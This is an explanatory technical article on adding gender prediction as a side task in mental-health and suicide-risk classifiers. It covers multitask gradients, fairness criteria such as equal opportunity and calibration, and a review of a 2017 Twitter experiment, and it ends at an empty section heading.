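# Predicting gender as a side task in mental-health classifiers: effects on accuracy and fairness

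## Mental-health classifiers, side tasks and measures of fairness

A mental-health classifier is a computer model that uses a person's writing to estimate whether they have a condition such as depression or have attempted suicide. Some developers also train these models to predict the writer's gender. In a typical case, a neural network takes a person's social media posts and produces a score between 0 and 1 for suicide risk. During training, it also produces a second score for whether the author is a man or a woman. The second score isn't needed after training, but developers add it because learning to predict gender may change the network's internal features in a way that improves the first score. It remains an open question whether this happens, and whether any improvement benefits men, women and people outside those two categories alike.

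### Main task, side task and shared layer

*Multi-Task Learning for Mental Health using Social Media Text* (Benton, Mitchell and Hovy, 2017) describes a network of this kind for Twitter users. The input is a list of numbers giving how often different sequences of one to five characters occur in a user's tweets. Each unit in the first hidden layer computes a weighted sum of these numbers and passes it on if it is positive. The outputs of this layer are the network's features, and the layer is called shared because every prediction uses them. Each prediction then has its own layer, followed by a single output.

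Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on all the tasks. Each task's errors change only the shared weights and that task's own weights above the shared layer. An error in predicting gender therefore changes features that the suicide prediction also uses, which is the only way the side task affects the risk score.

Multitask learning means training one network on several labels, with some layers shared. The main task is the prediction developers build the model to make, such as a past suicide attempt. A side task (most papers write "auxiliary task") is an extra prediction used to shape the shared layers. Multitask models are usually compared with a single-task model, which learns from only one label. Benton and colleagues gave their single-task networks as many adjustable weights as the multitask one, because size alone can improve a network's performance.

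Gender information is anything in a network's features that would let a second predictor recover gender. A network can carry gender information that its main task doesn't use, and a single-task network can acquire some without any gender labels because wording correlates with gender. A gender side task should add more. According to Hoiem's university course slides, *Data Bias and Fair ML*, such a task encourages the final feature layer to encode gender more directly. This describes a mechanism but leaves open whether the main task benefits.

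### Three uses of gender

A project can use gender as an input, as a training target or as a category for checking results, and people often confuse these uses.

If gender is an input, the model receives it along with the text, and whoever uses the model must supply it for each new person. If gender is a training target, it affects only the training errors, and the finished model needs only the text. Even in training, some people can lack a gender label. Benton and colleagues, for example, had hand-checked gender for 1,101 of their 9,611 users. If gender is used only for checking, the model doesn't use it in training or prediction. Evaluators split the test set by gender and compute each measure separately for each group, which is called disaggregated evaluation.

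Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, call a model "subgroup-aware" if it receives group membership as an input and "subgroup-agnostic" if it does not. By that definition, a network with a gender side task is subgroup-agnostic, however much gender information its features carry. Pfohl and colleagues show that adding group membership to the inputs of an ideal model can improve it only if membership still helps predict the outcome once the other inputs are taken into account. A side task cannot help in this way because it gives the finished model no new information about the person. It can only help the network make better use of the text, so evidence that gender is a useful input does not establish that it is a useful side task.

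Even when gender is left out of the inputs, a model can infer it from other features, and text contains many of these. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) call such features redundant encodings in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*.

Sex refers to bodily traits such as chromosomes and anatomy, while gender refers to identity and social role. Most datasets record only two values for either.

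### Where the labels come from

To learn the main task, a network needs examples of people who have the condition and people who do not. The easiest way to label them is to rely on what people say about themselves. Researchers search public posts for statements such as "I was diagnosed with depression" and count the people who wrote them as cases. For the data that Benton and colleagues used, a human annotator checked each statement, and the researchers then removed direct mentions of the diagnosis so that the network could not simply detect those. *Survey and Experiments on Mental Disorder Detection via Social Media* (2025) describes RSDD, a Reddit dataset built in the same way, with more than 9,000 self-declared cases and more than 107,000 others. New datasets such as *MindSET* (2025) still use this method.

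Control users are the people in a dataset whom nobody has identified as having a condition, though some of them will have one they never mentioned. Benton and colleagues used controls matched to the cases by gender, which makes the share of men similar in both groups. In such data, gender alone is almost no help in predicting who is a case, even if the condition is more common in one gender in the wider population.

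Questionnaires are harder to collect, because participants have to agree to fill them in. A common one is the PHQ-9, a short depression screener. Shani and Stade (2025), in *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research*, prefer structured interviews by a clinician and accept validated questionnaires as a reasonable second best. They note that questionnaires can pick up general distress as well as depression, and that the PHQ-9, which was designed for primary care, gives many false positives in specialist clinics. Researchers can also use diagnostic codes from clinical records or label clinical notes by hand. The clinical collections in *Mental Health Disorder Detection Beyond Social Media* (2026), a review of datasets, range from 66 to 37,211 items, and several have restricted access.

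Research in this field has relied mostly on weak labels. *Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media* (Chancellor and De Choudhury, 2020) reviewed 75 studies from 2013 to 2018. Seventeen took their labels from self-disclosure, 25 from signs of affiliation such as posting in a depression forum, 14 from screening questionnaires, and one from diagnostic codes in health records. *Methodologies for Monitoring Mental Health on Twitter* (Di Cara, Maggio and colleagues, 2023) found that only 16 of 119 Twitter datasets contained established facts about users' disorders.

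It is hard to say precisely how much this matters, but one experiment, which did not involve a gender side task, is worrying. In *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) trained a model on 412 Twitter users who had declared a schizophrenia diagnosis and 345 controls. They scored it by AUC, the chance that a random case gets a higher score than a random non-case, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model reached 0.80 on data like its training data, but only 0.38, worse than guessing, on patients with a clinical diagnosis and healthy volunteers. A model trained on other patients in the same clinical study reached 0.82. The clinical test set had only 29 people, and 99% of the posts in the clinical data came from Facebook, so the change of platform may explain part of the drop.

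Labels can also be wrong more often for one group than another. If men with depression declare it less often than women do, a larger share of them will be mislabeled as controls. Training then lowers the scores of people who write like these men, but the measured results for men still look fine because only declared cases count as depression.

### Counting errors, group by group

A score becomes a decision when someone sets a threshold and the model flags everyone who scores above it. Each person then falls into one of the four cells of a confusion matrix. Hoiem reused a worked example from a 2019 guest lecture by Margaret Mitchell, one of the three researchers behind the Twitter network. It shows one model's results for female and male patients. The counts are a classroom illustration and involve no side task. The false positive rates and the pooled column are calculated from those counts.

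| | Female patients | Male patients | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives (cases flagged) | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| False negatives (cases missed) | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| False positives (non-cases flagged) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| True negatives (non-cases not flagged) | 488 | 48 | 536 |
| Recall | 0.909 | 0.545 | 0.727 |
| False positive rate | 0.002 | 0.059 | 0.007 |
| Precision | 0.909 | 0.667 | 0.800 |

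Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, here 10 of 11 women and 6 of 11 men. The false positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom the model flags, here 1 of 489 women and 3 of 51 men. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the condition.

A developer who reports only the last column would give a recall of 16 out of 22, or 0.727. That figure differs from the recall for either group, and readers could not tell from it that the model misses nearly half the men. With ten times as many female cases and the same recall within each group, the pooled figure would rise to 0.876, although the model would find no more of the men. Accuracy is an even worse guide. The model classifies 552 of the 562 patients correctly, or 98%, mostly because so many of them are women without the condition.

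Splitting results by gender, though, leaves few cases in each group. With 11 cases per group, a standard 95% interval (Wilson's method) for recall runs from about 0.62 to 0.98 for women and from 0.28 to 0.79 for men, so the two intervals overlap. A gap this wide in a real study of this size would be a reason to collect more data before drawing conclusions about the model.

Precision depends on how common the condition is. Among 1,000 people, half of them cases, a model with recall of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.1 flags 300 cases and 50 others, so its precision is 86%. Among 1,000 people with only 10 cases, the same model flags 6 cases and 99 others, and its precision is below 6%. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) pooled 53 studies and estimated precision at 6% to 17% when they used realistic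 rates of the outcome. They warn that studies with equal numbers of cases and controls can report high precision as an artefact of their design. Precision can also differ between groups for this reason. If a condition is rarer in men than in women, a model with equal recall and equal false positive rates for both will still have lower precision for men.

### Ranking, thresholds and calibration

AUC requires no threshold because it depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave AUC unchanged but make the scores useless for decisions. A similar problem can affect one group alone. Suppose a model gives two women with the condition scores of 0.8 and 0.6 and two women without it 0.3 and 0.2, and gives the corresponding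 men half those scores. AUC is a perfect 1 within each group, but at a threshold of 0.5 the model flags both women with the condition and neither of the men with it.

Many studies also report recall at a fixed false positive rate, often 10%. Evaluators set the threshold so that the model flags one in ten people without the condition, then measure the share of people with the condition that it flags. Benton and colleagues chose this measure to limit false alarms before comparing models, because a wrong diagnosis can cause a patient undue stress. The limit usually applies to the whole sample, so it can hide differences between groups. With equal numbers of healthy women and men, an overall rate of 10% can mean 15% among the women and 5% among the men. Van Calster and colleagues argue that a threshold should depend on the harms of each kind of error, and they see no decision-analytic basis for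 fixing a minimum specificity (one minus the false positive rate) in advance. The fixed 10% rate is adequate for comparing two networks on one dataset, but not for deciding which threshold a clinic should use.

A model is well calibrated if its risk scores match how often the condition occurs. For example, about 20 in 100 of the people it assigns a 20% risk should have the condition. A model can be well calibrated overall but not within each gender, for instance if 30 in 100 of the men with that score have the condition and 10 in 100 of the women.

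### Equal opportunity and equalized odds

Hardt and colleagues introduced the two fairness criteria that recur most often in this field. Equal opportunity requires the same recall in every group:

P(flagged | case, woman) = P(flagged | case, man)

Equalized odds requires the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate for men and women. Mitchell's example meets neither requirement, because the model misses a larger share of ill men than of ill women and also wrongly flags a larger share of the men who are not ill than of the women who are not.

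Hardt and colleagues had loans and job offers in mind, where people want a positive decision. If a flag for suicide risk leads to an offer of help, it is an advantage, and equal recall is a natural requirement. If it can lead to an unwanted intervention, false alarms also do harm, and equalized odds fits better. Setting different thresholds for men and women after training can satisfy either criterion, but this makes gender an input to the decision and requires knowing every patient's gender.

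Neither criterion is a neutral measure of a model's quality. Pfohl and colleagues explain that when a condition is more common in one group than in another, a model that predicts as well as possible for each group will be calibrated within each but will generally violate equalized odds. If fewer men than women have depression, for example, accurate scores for men will tend to be lower, so a single threshold will tend to catch a smaller share of ill men than of ill women. A recall gap can therefore come from a poor model, a real difference in how common the condition is, or labels that miss cases in one group. To isolate the effect of a gender side task, researchers have to train the same network with and without it, test both versions on the same people, and compare how recall and false alarms change for men and for women.

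## Theory: how a gender side task changes shared features and error rates

Adding a gender task to a network's training changes one number, the weight given to gender errors. A short derivation shows how that weight changes the shared features, and why the change can raise recall for everyone or raise it for women while lowering it for men.

### The loss and its gradient

A loss is a number that measures how wrong a network's predictions are. *CRLoMTL* (2026), a paper on conflicts between tasks, gives the standard loss for multitask learning as a weighted sum of the losses for each task. For a suicide-risk network with a gender side task, that is

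L = Σᵢ (Rᵢ + λ mᵢ Gᵢ)

Here Rᵢ is person i's loss on the main task and Gᵢ is the loss on gender. Each is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. The weight λ sets how much gender errors count. The switch mᵢ is 1 for people with a gender label and 0 for everyone else, so an unlabelled person affects training only through the main task. Benton and colleagues trained this way, using whichever labels each user had. Only about one user in nine had a hand-checked gender, so a random batch of 256 would contain about 29 people who contribute to the gender term. The network learns about gender only from these labelled users, so it matters whether they resemble the rest.

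Suppose the network computes both predictions directly from the shared features h. The predicted risk p comes from a weighted sum u·h, and the predicted probability q that the person is a woman comes from another weighted sum, v·h. A sigmoid function turns each sum into a number between 0 and 1. Write y = 1 for a case and z = 1 for a woman. The gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the features change, is then

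∂L/∂hᵢ = (pᵢ − yᵢ) u + λ mᵢ (qᵢ − zᵢ) v

Training moves the features against the gradient. Suppose λ = 0.5 and the network gives a woman with the condition a risk of 0.3 and a 0.6 probability of being a woman. Her gradient is −0.7u − 0.2v, so training pushes her features along u, which raises her predicted risk, and a little along v, which raises her predicted probability of being a woman. For a man with the same two scores, the gender term is +0.3v, so training pushes his features in the opposite direction to v. Without gender labels, both gradients would contain only the u term.

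Training can't move one person's features alone, because everyone shares the weights θ that compute them. The chain rule passes the combined gradient down to those weights and adds it up over people:

∂L/∂θ = Σᵢ (∂hᵢ/∂θ)ᵀ ∂L/∂hᵢ

Correcting the gender prediction for one woman therefore also changes the features and risk scores of people who write like her. The directions u and v vary from person to person when each task has its own layer above the shared one, as in the Twitter network, but the two terms still add in the same way.

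### Positive, zero and negative weights

In a gender side task, λ is above zero, and the gender term pushes women's features one way along v and men's the other, which moves the two groups apart. When λ is zero, the gender term does not affect the shared layer, so the network is a single-task model. Once this model is trained, researchers can still fit a gender predictor to its features to measure how much gender information they contain.

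When λ is below zero, training pushes the two groups' features together, which is the idea behind adversarial training. But putting a negative λ into the loss above would not work, because the gender output would learn to label women as men and men as women. An output that is always wrong reveals gender as fully as one that is always right. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) solved this problem with a gradient reversal layer, which passes the features to the second predictor unchanged but multiplies the gradient by a negative number during backpropagation. The second predictor still learns to reduce its own error, while the shared layer learns features that increase that error.

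Ganin and Lempitsky wanted image classifiers to work on pictures from a new source, so they used each picture's source as the second label. They point out that without gradient reversal, training would make the features differ between sources. A gender side task deliberately makes the features differ between women and men. In *Dataset Distribution Impacts Model Fairness*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2024) tested a side task with and without reversal on skin-lesion images, using patient sex as the second label. The version without reversal had no significant effect on the performance gap between the sexes.

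### Why learning gender could help

*Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997) gives the classic explanation of why side tasks work. A network with limited data can find many sets of features that fit its main labels. A side task favours the sets that also explain the side labels, and these tend to work better on new people if the tasks are related. Caruana calls this an inductive bias, meaning anything that makes a learning method prefer some solutions to others.

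None of his experiments used gender as a side task. In the medical one, the network estimated pneumonia patients' risk of death from 30 measurements available before admission, including age and sex, and the side tasks were to predict 35 laboratory results that doctors would only have later. Among patients the network ranked as low-risk, the death rate was 6% to 12% lower with the side tasks, depending on the cut-off, and the difference was significant at three of five cut-offs. Laboratory results describe how ill a patient is, so they are more closely related to the risk of death than gender is to suicide risk.

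Caruana attributes the benefit to several mechanisms, all of which depend on adding the tasks' gradients at the shared layer. He calls the basic one data amplification. Suppose the suicide label and the gender label both depend on some feature of the text, such as how often a person writes about their family, and both labels are noisy. A network that learns both tasks gets two noisy signals about that feature. Averaging two independent, equally noisy signals halves the variance, much as doubling the data would.

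Better signals also help the network learn which inputs matter. The Twitter network received the frequencies of 5,000 character sequences, and a few hundred cases are too few to identify the relevant ones. If gender depends on some of the same sequences, gender labels help to pick them out. A network may also learn a useful feature easily from one task but hardly at all from the other. The second task can then use the feature learned from the first, which Caruana calls eavesdropping.

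Two tasks can be related even when their labels are uncorrelated. Caruana drew two random numbers, A and B, and trained a network to compute a function of A + B. A second function, of A − B, was almost uncorrelated with the first. Supplying it as an extra input left the error almost unchanged (0.0647 against 0.0648), but using it as a side task lowered the error to 0.0631, because both functions require the network to compute A and B. Caruana designed the example to show this effect, and the gain is under 3%, but it suggests that a gender task could help even in data with gender-matched controls, if both predictions depend on the same wording.

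Side tasks also influence which solution a network reaches when several fit equally well. In another constructed experiment, one task could reach solutions A or B and the other A or C. When trained together, both usually reached A. When Caruana changed the first task so that training strongly favored B, the second task usually reached C, although training it alone favored neither A nor C. A gender task could likewise move a suicide-risk network to a solution with the same overall accuracy but a different split of errors between men and women.

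A side task can also act as regularization, meaning that it keeps a network from fitting accidents in its training data. Benton and colleagues describe their side tasks partly in these terms. Even an unrelated task might do this by adding noise to the gradient. Caruana tested for this effect by randomly shuffling the side labels among the training examples, which keeps the extra outputs but breaks their relation to the main task. The benefit disappeared on all three of his problems. Researchers could run the same test with gender. If shuffled labels help as much as real ones, the gain does not come from the gender information.

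### When the tasks conflict

Let A now stand for the gradient of the main loss with respect to the shared weights, and B for the gradient of the gender loss. After a small training step of size μ, the main loss changes by about

−μ (|A|² + λ A·B)

The gender task speeds up learning on the main task if A·B is positive and slows it down if A·B is negative. When A·B is negative, a large enough λ makes the main loss rise. With |A|² = 1 and A·B = −1.6, for example, the main loss still falls at λ = 0.5 but rises at λ = 1. *CRLoMTL* describes a negative A·B as a common indicator of conflict. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (2018) proposes ignoring the side task at every step where A·B is negative.

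That remedy relies on the combined gradient, which can hide harm to particular groups. Suppose u and v partly align, so that features typical of women's writing also raise the risk score. Each step on the gender task then raises women's scores and lowers men's. This makes scores more accurate for women with the condition and men without it, but less accurate for women without the condition and for men with it, whom the model is already at risk of missing. If the training data contain few male cases, A·B can be positive overall even though the gender task makes the scores worse for nearly all of them. Training on the main task can remove the problem by turning u away from v, but it is unlikely to do so if the alignment lowers the total loss.

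Gradient conflict during training also doesn't reliably predict the final result. *ForkMerge* (2023) compared gradient similarity with the actual gain or loss from side tasks and found no strong correlation. The harm could even be worse when the gradients agreed closely. One reason is that a conflicting side task raises the training loss but can reduce overfitting, so the network may still do better on new data. *CORE-MTL* (2026), which deals with images, looks for the cause of conflict in misleading shortcuts that several tasks share. *Characterization of Transfer Using Multi-task Learning Curves* (2025) notes that the theory of networks with shared hidden layers remains unsettled.

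Caruana advised testing multitask learning on each new problem. In his pneumonia data, one additional side task cut errors by 11% among the patients ranked safest but raised them by a non-significant 2% at the widest cut-off. He also found that performance often drops when the shared layer is too small for all the tasks, and that a side task that starts to overfit can make the main task overfit too. A gender task with few labelled people could easily cause this overfitting.

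*ForkMerge* found that a suitable λ both reduces harm and increases benefit. Developers usually choose such settings by overall performance on a validation set. If most of the cases in that set are women, the value they choose will mainly suit women.

### Encoding gender and using it

Gender information in the shared features affects the risk scores through the weight that the risk output gives it, which is learned from the main task. Suppose the side task causes the average woman to be 3 units higher than the average man along one direction in those features. If the risk output gives that direction a weight of zero, the difference doesn't affect the scores. If the weight is 0.2, women score 0.6 higher than men on average, all else being equal.

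Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) studied this distinction in chest X-rays in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*. They write that two tasks may need different features, use the same features but weight them differently, or be so entangled that solving one partly solves the other. Only the last case requires a disease prediction to depend on sex.

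Researchers trained one network to predict disease, sex and race together. This is close to a gender side task, although it uses images and has a third label. Sex became the largest source of variation in the features. Disease varied mostly along a separate, perpendicular direction, and AUC for disease stayed within about 0.01 of the single-task network's on both datasets. The side tasks made the network encode sex much more strongly but did not improve accuracy. There was no clear sign that the disease output used sex, though the researchers caution that their plots could miss weak links.

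They also showed that a new predictor could recover sex from X-rays using the features of a network trained only on everyday photographs, not X-rays. Its AUC was above 0.90 because the X-rays contained information about sex and the network's features had kept it. Finding gender information in a suicide-risk network is therefore not enough to show that its risk scores depend on gender.

### How gender information could help everyone

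The strongest argument for a gender side task is that the same words can mean different things in men's and women's posts. Suppose 60% of men at risk and 5% of other men use a certain phrase, while 40% of women use it whether or not they are at risk. A second phrase has the reverse pattern, so 60% of women at risk and 5% of other women use it, while 40% of men use it whether or not they are at risk. Suppose also that men and women are equal in number and equally often at risk, and that people use the two phrases independently. Because the pattern is symmetric, each rule below gives the same results for men and women.

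| Rule | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flag anyone who uses either phrase | 76% | 43% |
| Flag anyone who uses both phrases | 24% | 2% |
| Flag men for the first phrase and women for the second | 60% | 5% |

A rule that ignores gender could match the 5% false positive rate by flagging everyone who uses both phrases and a random 7% of those who use only one. Its recall would be 28%, less than half the gender-aware rule's. Hoiem lists better prediction for under-represented groups as a possible benefit of side tasks, and this is one way it could happen.

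The network has to combine the phrase and gender, because neither is enough alone. If phrase and man are each coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no, a unit that computes phrase + man − 1 and passes on only positive results is active only for men who use the phrase. The hidden layers above the shared layer in the Twitter network could learn such a unit. A single-task network could also learn it with enough data, but the side task makes the gender feature easier to learn.

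The finished network has to infer gender from the text. If it misclassifies a man as a woman, it applies the women's rule to him and flags him with a 40% probability whether or not he is at risk, which makes its output useless for him. If 10% of people were misclassified, recall would fall only slightly, to 58%, and the false positive rate would rise to 8.5%. The averages would still look good, but most of the harm would fall on people whose writing is unusual for their gender. Both rules may fail for people who are neither men nor women, and a side task with two labels gives the network no information about them.

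### How gender information could miss more men

Gender can also shift scores by a constant, as in the example of women scoring 0.6 higher. Suppose that before any shift, men's and women's scores follow the same bell curves, with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for people without the condition and on 1.5 for people with it. A threshold of 1.28 then flags 10% of the people without the condition, and recall is 0.59 for both men and women.

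Now assume that the model adds 0.3 to every woman's score and subtracts 0.3 from every man's, and that evaluators reset the threshold to keep the overall false positive rate at 10%. Women make up 75% of the cases. The result depends on how many of the controls are women.

| | Overall recall | Women's recall | Men's recall | Women's false positive rate | Men's false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
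| No shift | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Shift, controls 50% women | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Shift, controls 75% women | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

In the second row, a developer would see overall recall improve, because the model finds about 27 more women and 14 fewer men among 400 cases. The loss among men would not show in AUC either, which stays at 0.86 within each gender and rises to 0.87 for the whole sample. In the third row, the same shift lowers overall recall, and recall still falls most for men.

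The shift is an assumption. A side task makes it possible by giving the network a clear gender feature, but the main task need not use that feature this way, and a single-task model could produce the same shift from gendered wording. The side task matters less than whether the shift improves accuracy on the training data. When women are 75% of cases and 50% of controls, the odds of being a case are three times as high for women as for men. For these bell curves, accuracy is then highest when women's scores are ln(3)/1.5 = 0.73 above men's, slightly more than the assumed 0.6. When women are 75% of both groups, gender doesn't help identify cases, and the most accurate gap is zero. Controls matched by gender, like those in the Twitter data, should therefore discourage the shift.

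Real classifiers show differences of this kind at a single threshold. Glocker and colleagues set one threshold to give their single-task X-ray models a 20% false positive rate overall. AUC was similar across groups, but on one dataset the false positive rate for the label "no finding" was 5 points higher for Black patients. Much of the difference disappeared when the researchers rebalanced the test sets for race, age and how common the label was.

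### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

Whether the shift counts as an error depends on the fairness criterion. Suppose a classifier gives everyone a risk score of either 60% or 10%, and flags those with 60%. For both genders, each score matches the share of people with that score who have the condition, but the condition is twice as common overall in women as in men.

| | Women | Men |
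|---|---|---|
| People with a 60% score | 400, of whom 240 are cases | 100, of whom 60 are cases |
| People with a 10% score | 600, of whom 60 are cases | 900, of whom 90 are cases |
| All cases | 300 of 1,000 | 150 of 1,000 |
| Recall | 80% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 23% | 5% |

The classifier is calibrated for each gender but misses a much larger share of the men. To raise men's recall to 80%, a clinic would have to flag two-thirds of the men with a 10% score, chosen at random, and the false positive rate for men would jump to 68%. Better information about the men could help, but simple arithmetic sets a limit:

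false positive rate = recall × (1 − precision)/precision × prevalence/(1 − prevalence)

With two scores, calibration fixes precision at 60% for both genders. If recall is also equal, the false positive rates must differ because prevalence, the share of people who have the condition, differs between them.

Finer calibrated scores can have matching error rates for men and women at one threshold, but not at every threshold. If the rates matched at every threshold, a given score would be equally strong evidence of illness in a man and in a woman. The same score would then mean a higher risk in the group where the condition is more common, so it could not be calibrated for both. Both properties can hold only if the condition is equally common in both groups or the classifier makes no errors.

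The bell-curve example shows the same conflict. Without the shift, error rates are equal for men and women. With it, scores would be calibrated for both genders if women's odds of the condition were about 2.5 times men's (e raised to the power 0.6 × 1.5). In that case, the shift would pass a check for calibration within each gender but fail a check for equal opportunity, because it lowers men's recall. If men and women had equal odds of the condition, the shift would fail both checks.

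### Using gender in training but not at prediction

In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) examined what they call disparate learning processes, methods that use a protected attribute in training but produce a classifier that doesn't receive it. A gender side task fits their formal definition, because training uses features, outcomes and gender and returns a function of the features alone. But the methods they studied also aim to make the share of positive decisions similar across groups. A side task doesn't, so only part of their criticism applies to it.

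Lipton and colleagues point out that if some calculation g recovers gender z from the text x, any rule f(x, z) that uses gender can be rewritten as f(x, g(x)), which uses only text. They admit that perfect recovery is unlikely, but a gender side task trains the network to recover gender as accurately as it can. Leaving gender out of the inputs is therefore no evidence that the model treats men and women alike.

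They also argue that when the features reveal gender only partly, these methods treat people differently within each gender. They simulated 2,000 job candidates whose past hiring had depended only on experience, with women having less experience on average and longer hair. A method designed to equalize hiring rates nearly did so, but partly by favouring long hair, and it rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience. They also added artificial discrimination against women to real graduate admissions data. A similar adjustment there changed 43 applicants from admitted to rejected, including five women whose other features resembled those of male applicants.

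A side task creates the same risk for people whose writing is unusual for their gender, as the phrase example showed. The hiring method favoured long hair because it had to raise the number of women hired, but a side task does not constrain decision rates, so it may move scores in favour of either gender or not at all.

Lipton and colleagues' main theorem is that, for any chosen share of positive decisions in each group, the most accurate rule estimates each person's risk from both the features and the protected attribute, then applies a separate threshold to each group. A classifier that doesn't take the attribute as an input can at best match this rule's accuracy. The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier was trained, so it applies equally to networks with and without a gender side task and gives no reason to prefer either. Lipton and colleagues add that their results do not directly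 apply to equal opportunity.

If a clinic knows each patient's gender, separate thresholds would solve the bell-curve problem. Thresholds of 1.58 for women and 0.98 for men cancel the shift and restore recall to 0.59 for both.

The theorem also assumes complete knowledge of the true probabilities. A developer with that knowledge would gain nothing from a side task, since the benefits Caruana describes come from learning with scarce and noisy data. Experiments on trained networks are needed to determine whether a gender task helps with such data, and whom it helps.

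## The 2017 Twitter experiment on suicide attempts and gender

Research on gender side tasks in mental-health classifiers starts with the Twitter network described earlier. Benton, Mitchell and Hovy (2017), in *Multitask Learning for Mental Health Conditions with Limited Social Media Data*, say they were the first to use multitask learning to predict mental-health conditions from Twitter posts. They later revised this conference paper under a new title, adding a warning about misuse and a fuller table of users. Benton (2018) reports the same results in one chapter of a doctoral thesis, *Learning Representations of Social Media Users*, so the two versions of the paper and the thesis chapter count as one experiment.

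Benton and colleagues added gender prediction because patterns of mental illness differ between women and men, and because earlier work on social media had found that modelling the author's gender improved other kinds of text classification.

### The users

The researchers combined three existing collections of Twitter users. The first included users who had declared a diagnosis of anxiety, bipolar disorder, depression, panic disorder, an eating disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) or schizophrenia. The second included users who had declared a suicide attempt. The third came from a 2015 research competition on detecting depression and PTSD. Including controls, the combined dataset had 9,611 users, with an average of 3,521 tweets each.

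The dataset includes 1,208 users who had declared a suicide attempt (attempters). Users could have several labels, and 1,148 of the 1,400 users labeled with depression were also labeled with anxiety. But only 149 of the attempters had a depression label, and only 45 had an anxiety label. These numbers look far too low, since Benton and colleagues cite a figure that over 90% of people who die by suicide have a mental-health condition. The likely reason is that the attempters came from a separate collection. If training treated everyone without a depression label as free of depression, the network learned from many wrong labels.

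There are 4,820 controls and 4,791 users with a condition. The matching used inferred gender because nobody had checked most users' gender by hand. Benton writes in the thesis that the matching also took age into account.

### Training and comparison models

The researchers used three fifths of the users to train the models, one fifth to tune their settings and one fifth for the final test. Every model received the same character-sequence frequencies as input. For each model, the researchers tried hidden layers of 16 to 2,048 units and eight strengths of a penalty on large weights, then kept the version with the lowest loss on the tuning users.

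The researchers trained the multitask network in two stages. In the first, which lasted 5,000 steps, each batch of users updated the shared layer and the separate layers of all ten tasks: suicide attempt, the seven diagnoses, gender, and whether the user had any condition. In the second, they froze the shared layer and trained each task's own layers for another 1,000 steps. Errors in predicting gender could therefore affect the shared features only in the first stage. During the second stage, training could still change how much the suicide-attempt layers relied on any gender information in those features.

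Benton and colleagues do not mention giving each task its own weight. If every label counted equally, gender had little influence on the shared layer, because it supplied about 1% of the labels. A batch of 256 users contains about 29 gender labels and 2,304 labels for the other nine tasks.

The experiment compared the multitask network with a single-task network of the same size and with logistic regression, which has no hidden layer and computes a risk score directly from a weighted sum of the inputs.

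### AUC with and without the gender task

To find out which side tasks mattered, the researchers retrained the network with different sets of them, a procedure known as ablation. They did this for four main tasks. Two of the networks differ only in whether they include gender as a side task, so comparing them isolates its effect. The last column is calculated from the published AUCs.

| Main task | Logistic regression | Single-task network | All conditions, no gender | All conditions and gender | Change from gender |
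|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide attempt | 0.817 | 0.810 | 0.833 | 0.835 | +0.002 |
| Anxiety | 0.791 | 0.777 | 0.786 | 0.813 | +0.027 |
| Bipolar disorder | 0.723 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0.752 | +0.009 |
| Depression | 0.763 | 0.749 | 0.772 | 0.769 | −0.003 |

For suicide attempts, the full multitask network's AUC was 0.025 higher than the single-task network's. Adding the other conditions as tasks accounted for 0.023 of that gain, and adding gender accounted for 0.002. If each of 1,000 random pairs contained one person who had attempted suicide and one who had not, the network with the gender task would rank about two more pairs correctly than the one without it.

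A difference this small could easily be due to chance. The test fold holds about 242 attempters and 964 controls, so by Hanley and McNeil's formula, an AUC of 0.835 has a standard error of about 0.017. Comparing two networks on the same people is more precise, because they tend to make errors on the same people. But even if the two AUC estimates had a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of their difference would be about 0.007, more than three times the observed difference. By the same calculation, the changes for bipolar disorder and depression are also smaller than one standard error.

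Anxiety is the exception, with a gain of 0.027. The test fold has about 481 people with anxiety, so this gain is two standard errors if the estimates have a correlation of 0.5 and more than four if it is 0.9. Without the gender task, the multitask network did slightly worse on anxiety than logistic regression, but with the task it did significantly better than both comparison models.

That is the best evidence in the experiment for a gender side task, but it has two weaknesses. First, the significance markers in the table compare each network with logistic regression and with the single-task network, not with the same network without the gender task. Two networks can fall on opposite sides of a significance threshold without differing significantly from each other. Benton and colleagues write only that the difference from adding gender "is not statistically significant for most tasks", and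 they don't name the exceptions. Second, training starts from random weights, so two runs of the same network can give different AUCs. The researchers cite advice to repeat training from several starting points, but they report one figure for each set of tasks and no measure of variation between runs.

The ablation also doesn't test gender as the only side task, because every network that predicts gender predicts all the conditions too. Smaller sets of side tasks did not always help. When the only side task was predicting whether a user had any condition, AUC for suicide attempts was 0.797, lower than the single-task network's 0.810. Adding anxiety and panic disorder as side tasks lowered it to 0.792.

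The single-task network is also a weak baseline. It did worse than logistic regression on all four tasks, and on bipolar disorder it did little better than guessing. Benton similarly observes in the thesis that neural networks beat logistic regression only when they are trained with the extra tasks. The full network scores 0.018 higher than logistic regression for suicide attempts and 0.006 higher for depression.

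### Recall, and the accuracy of gender prediction

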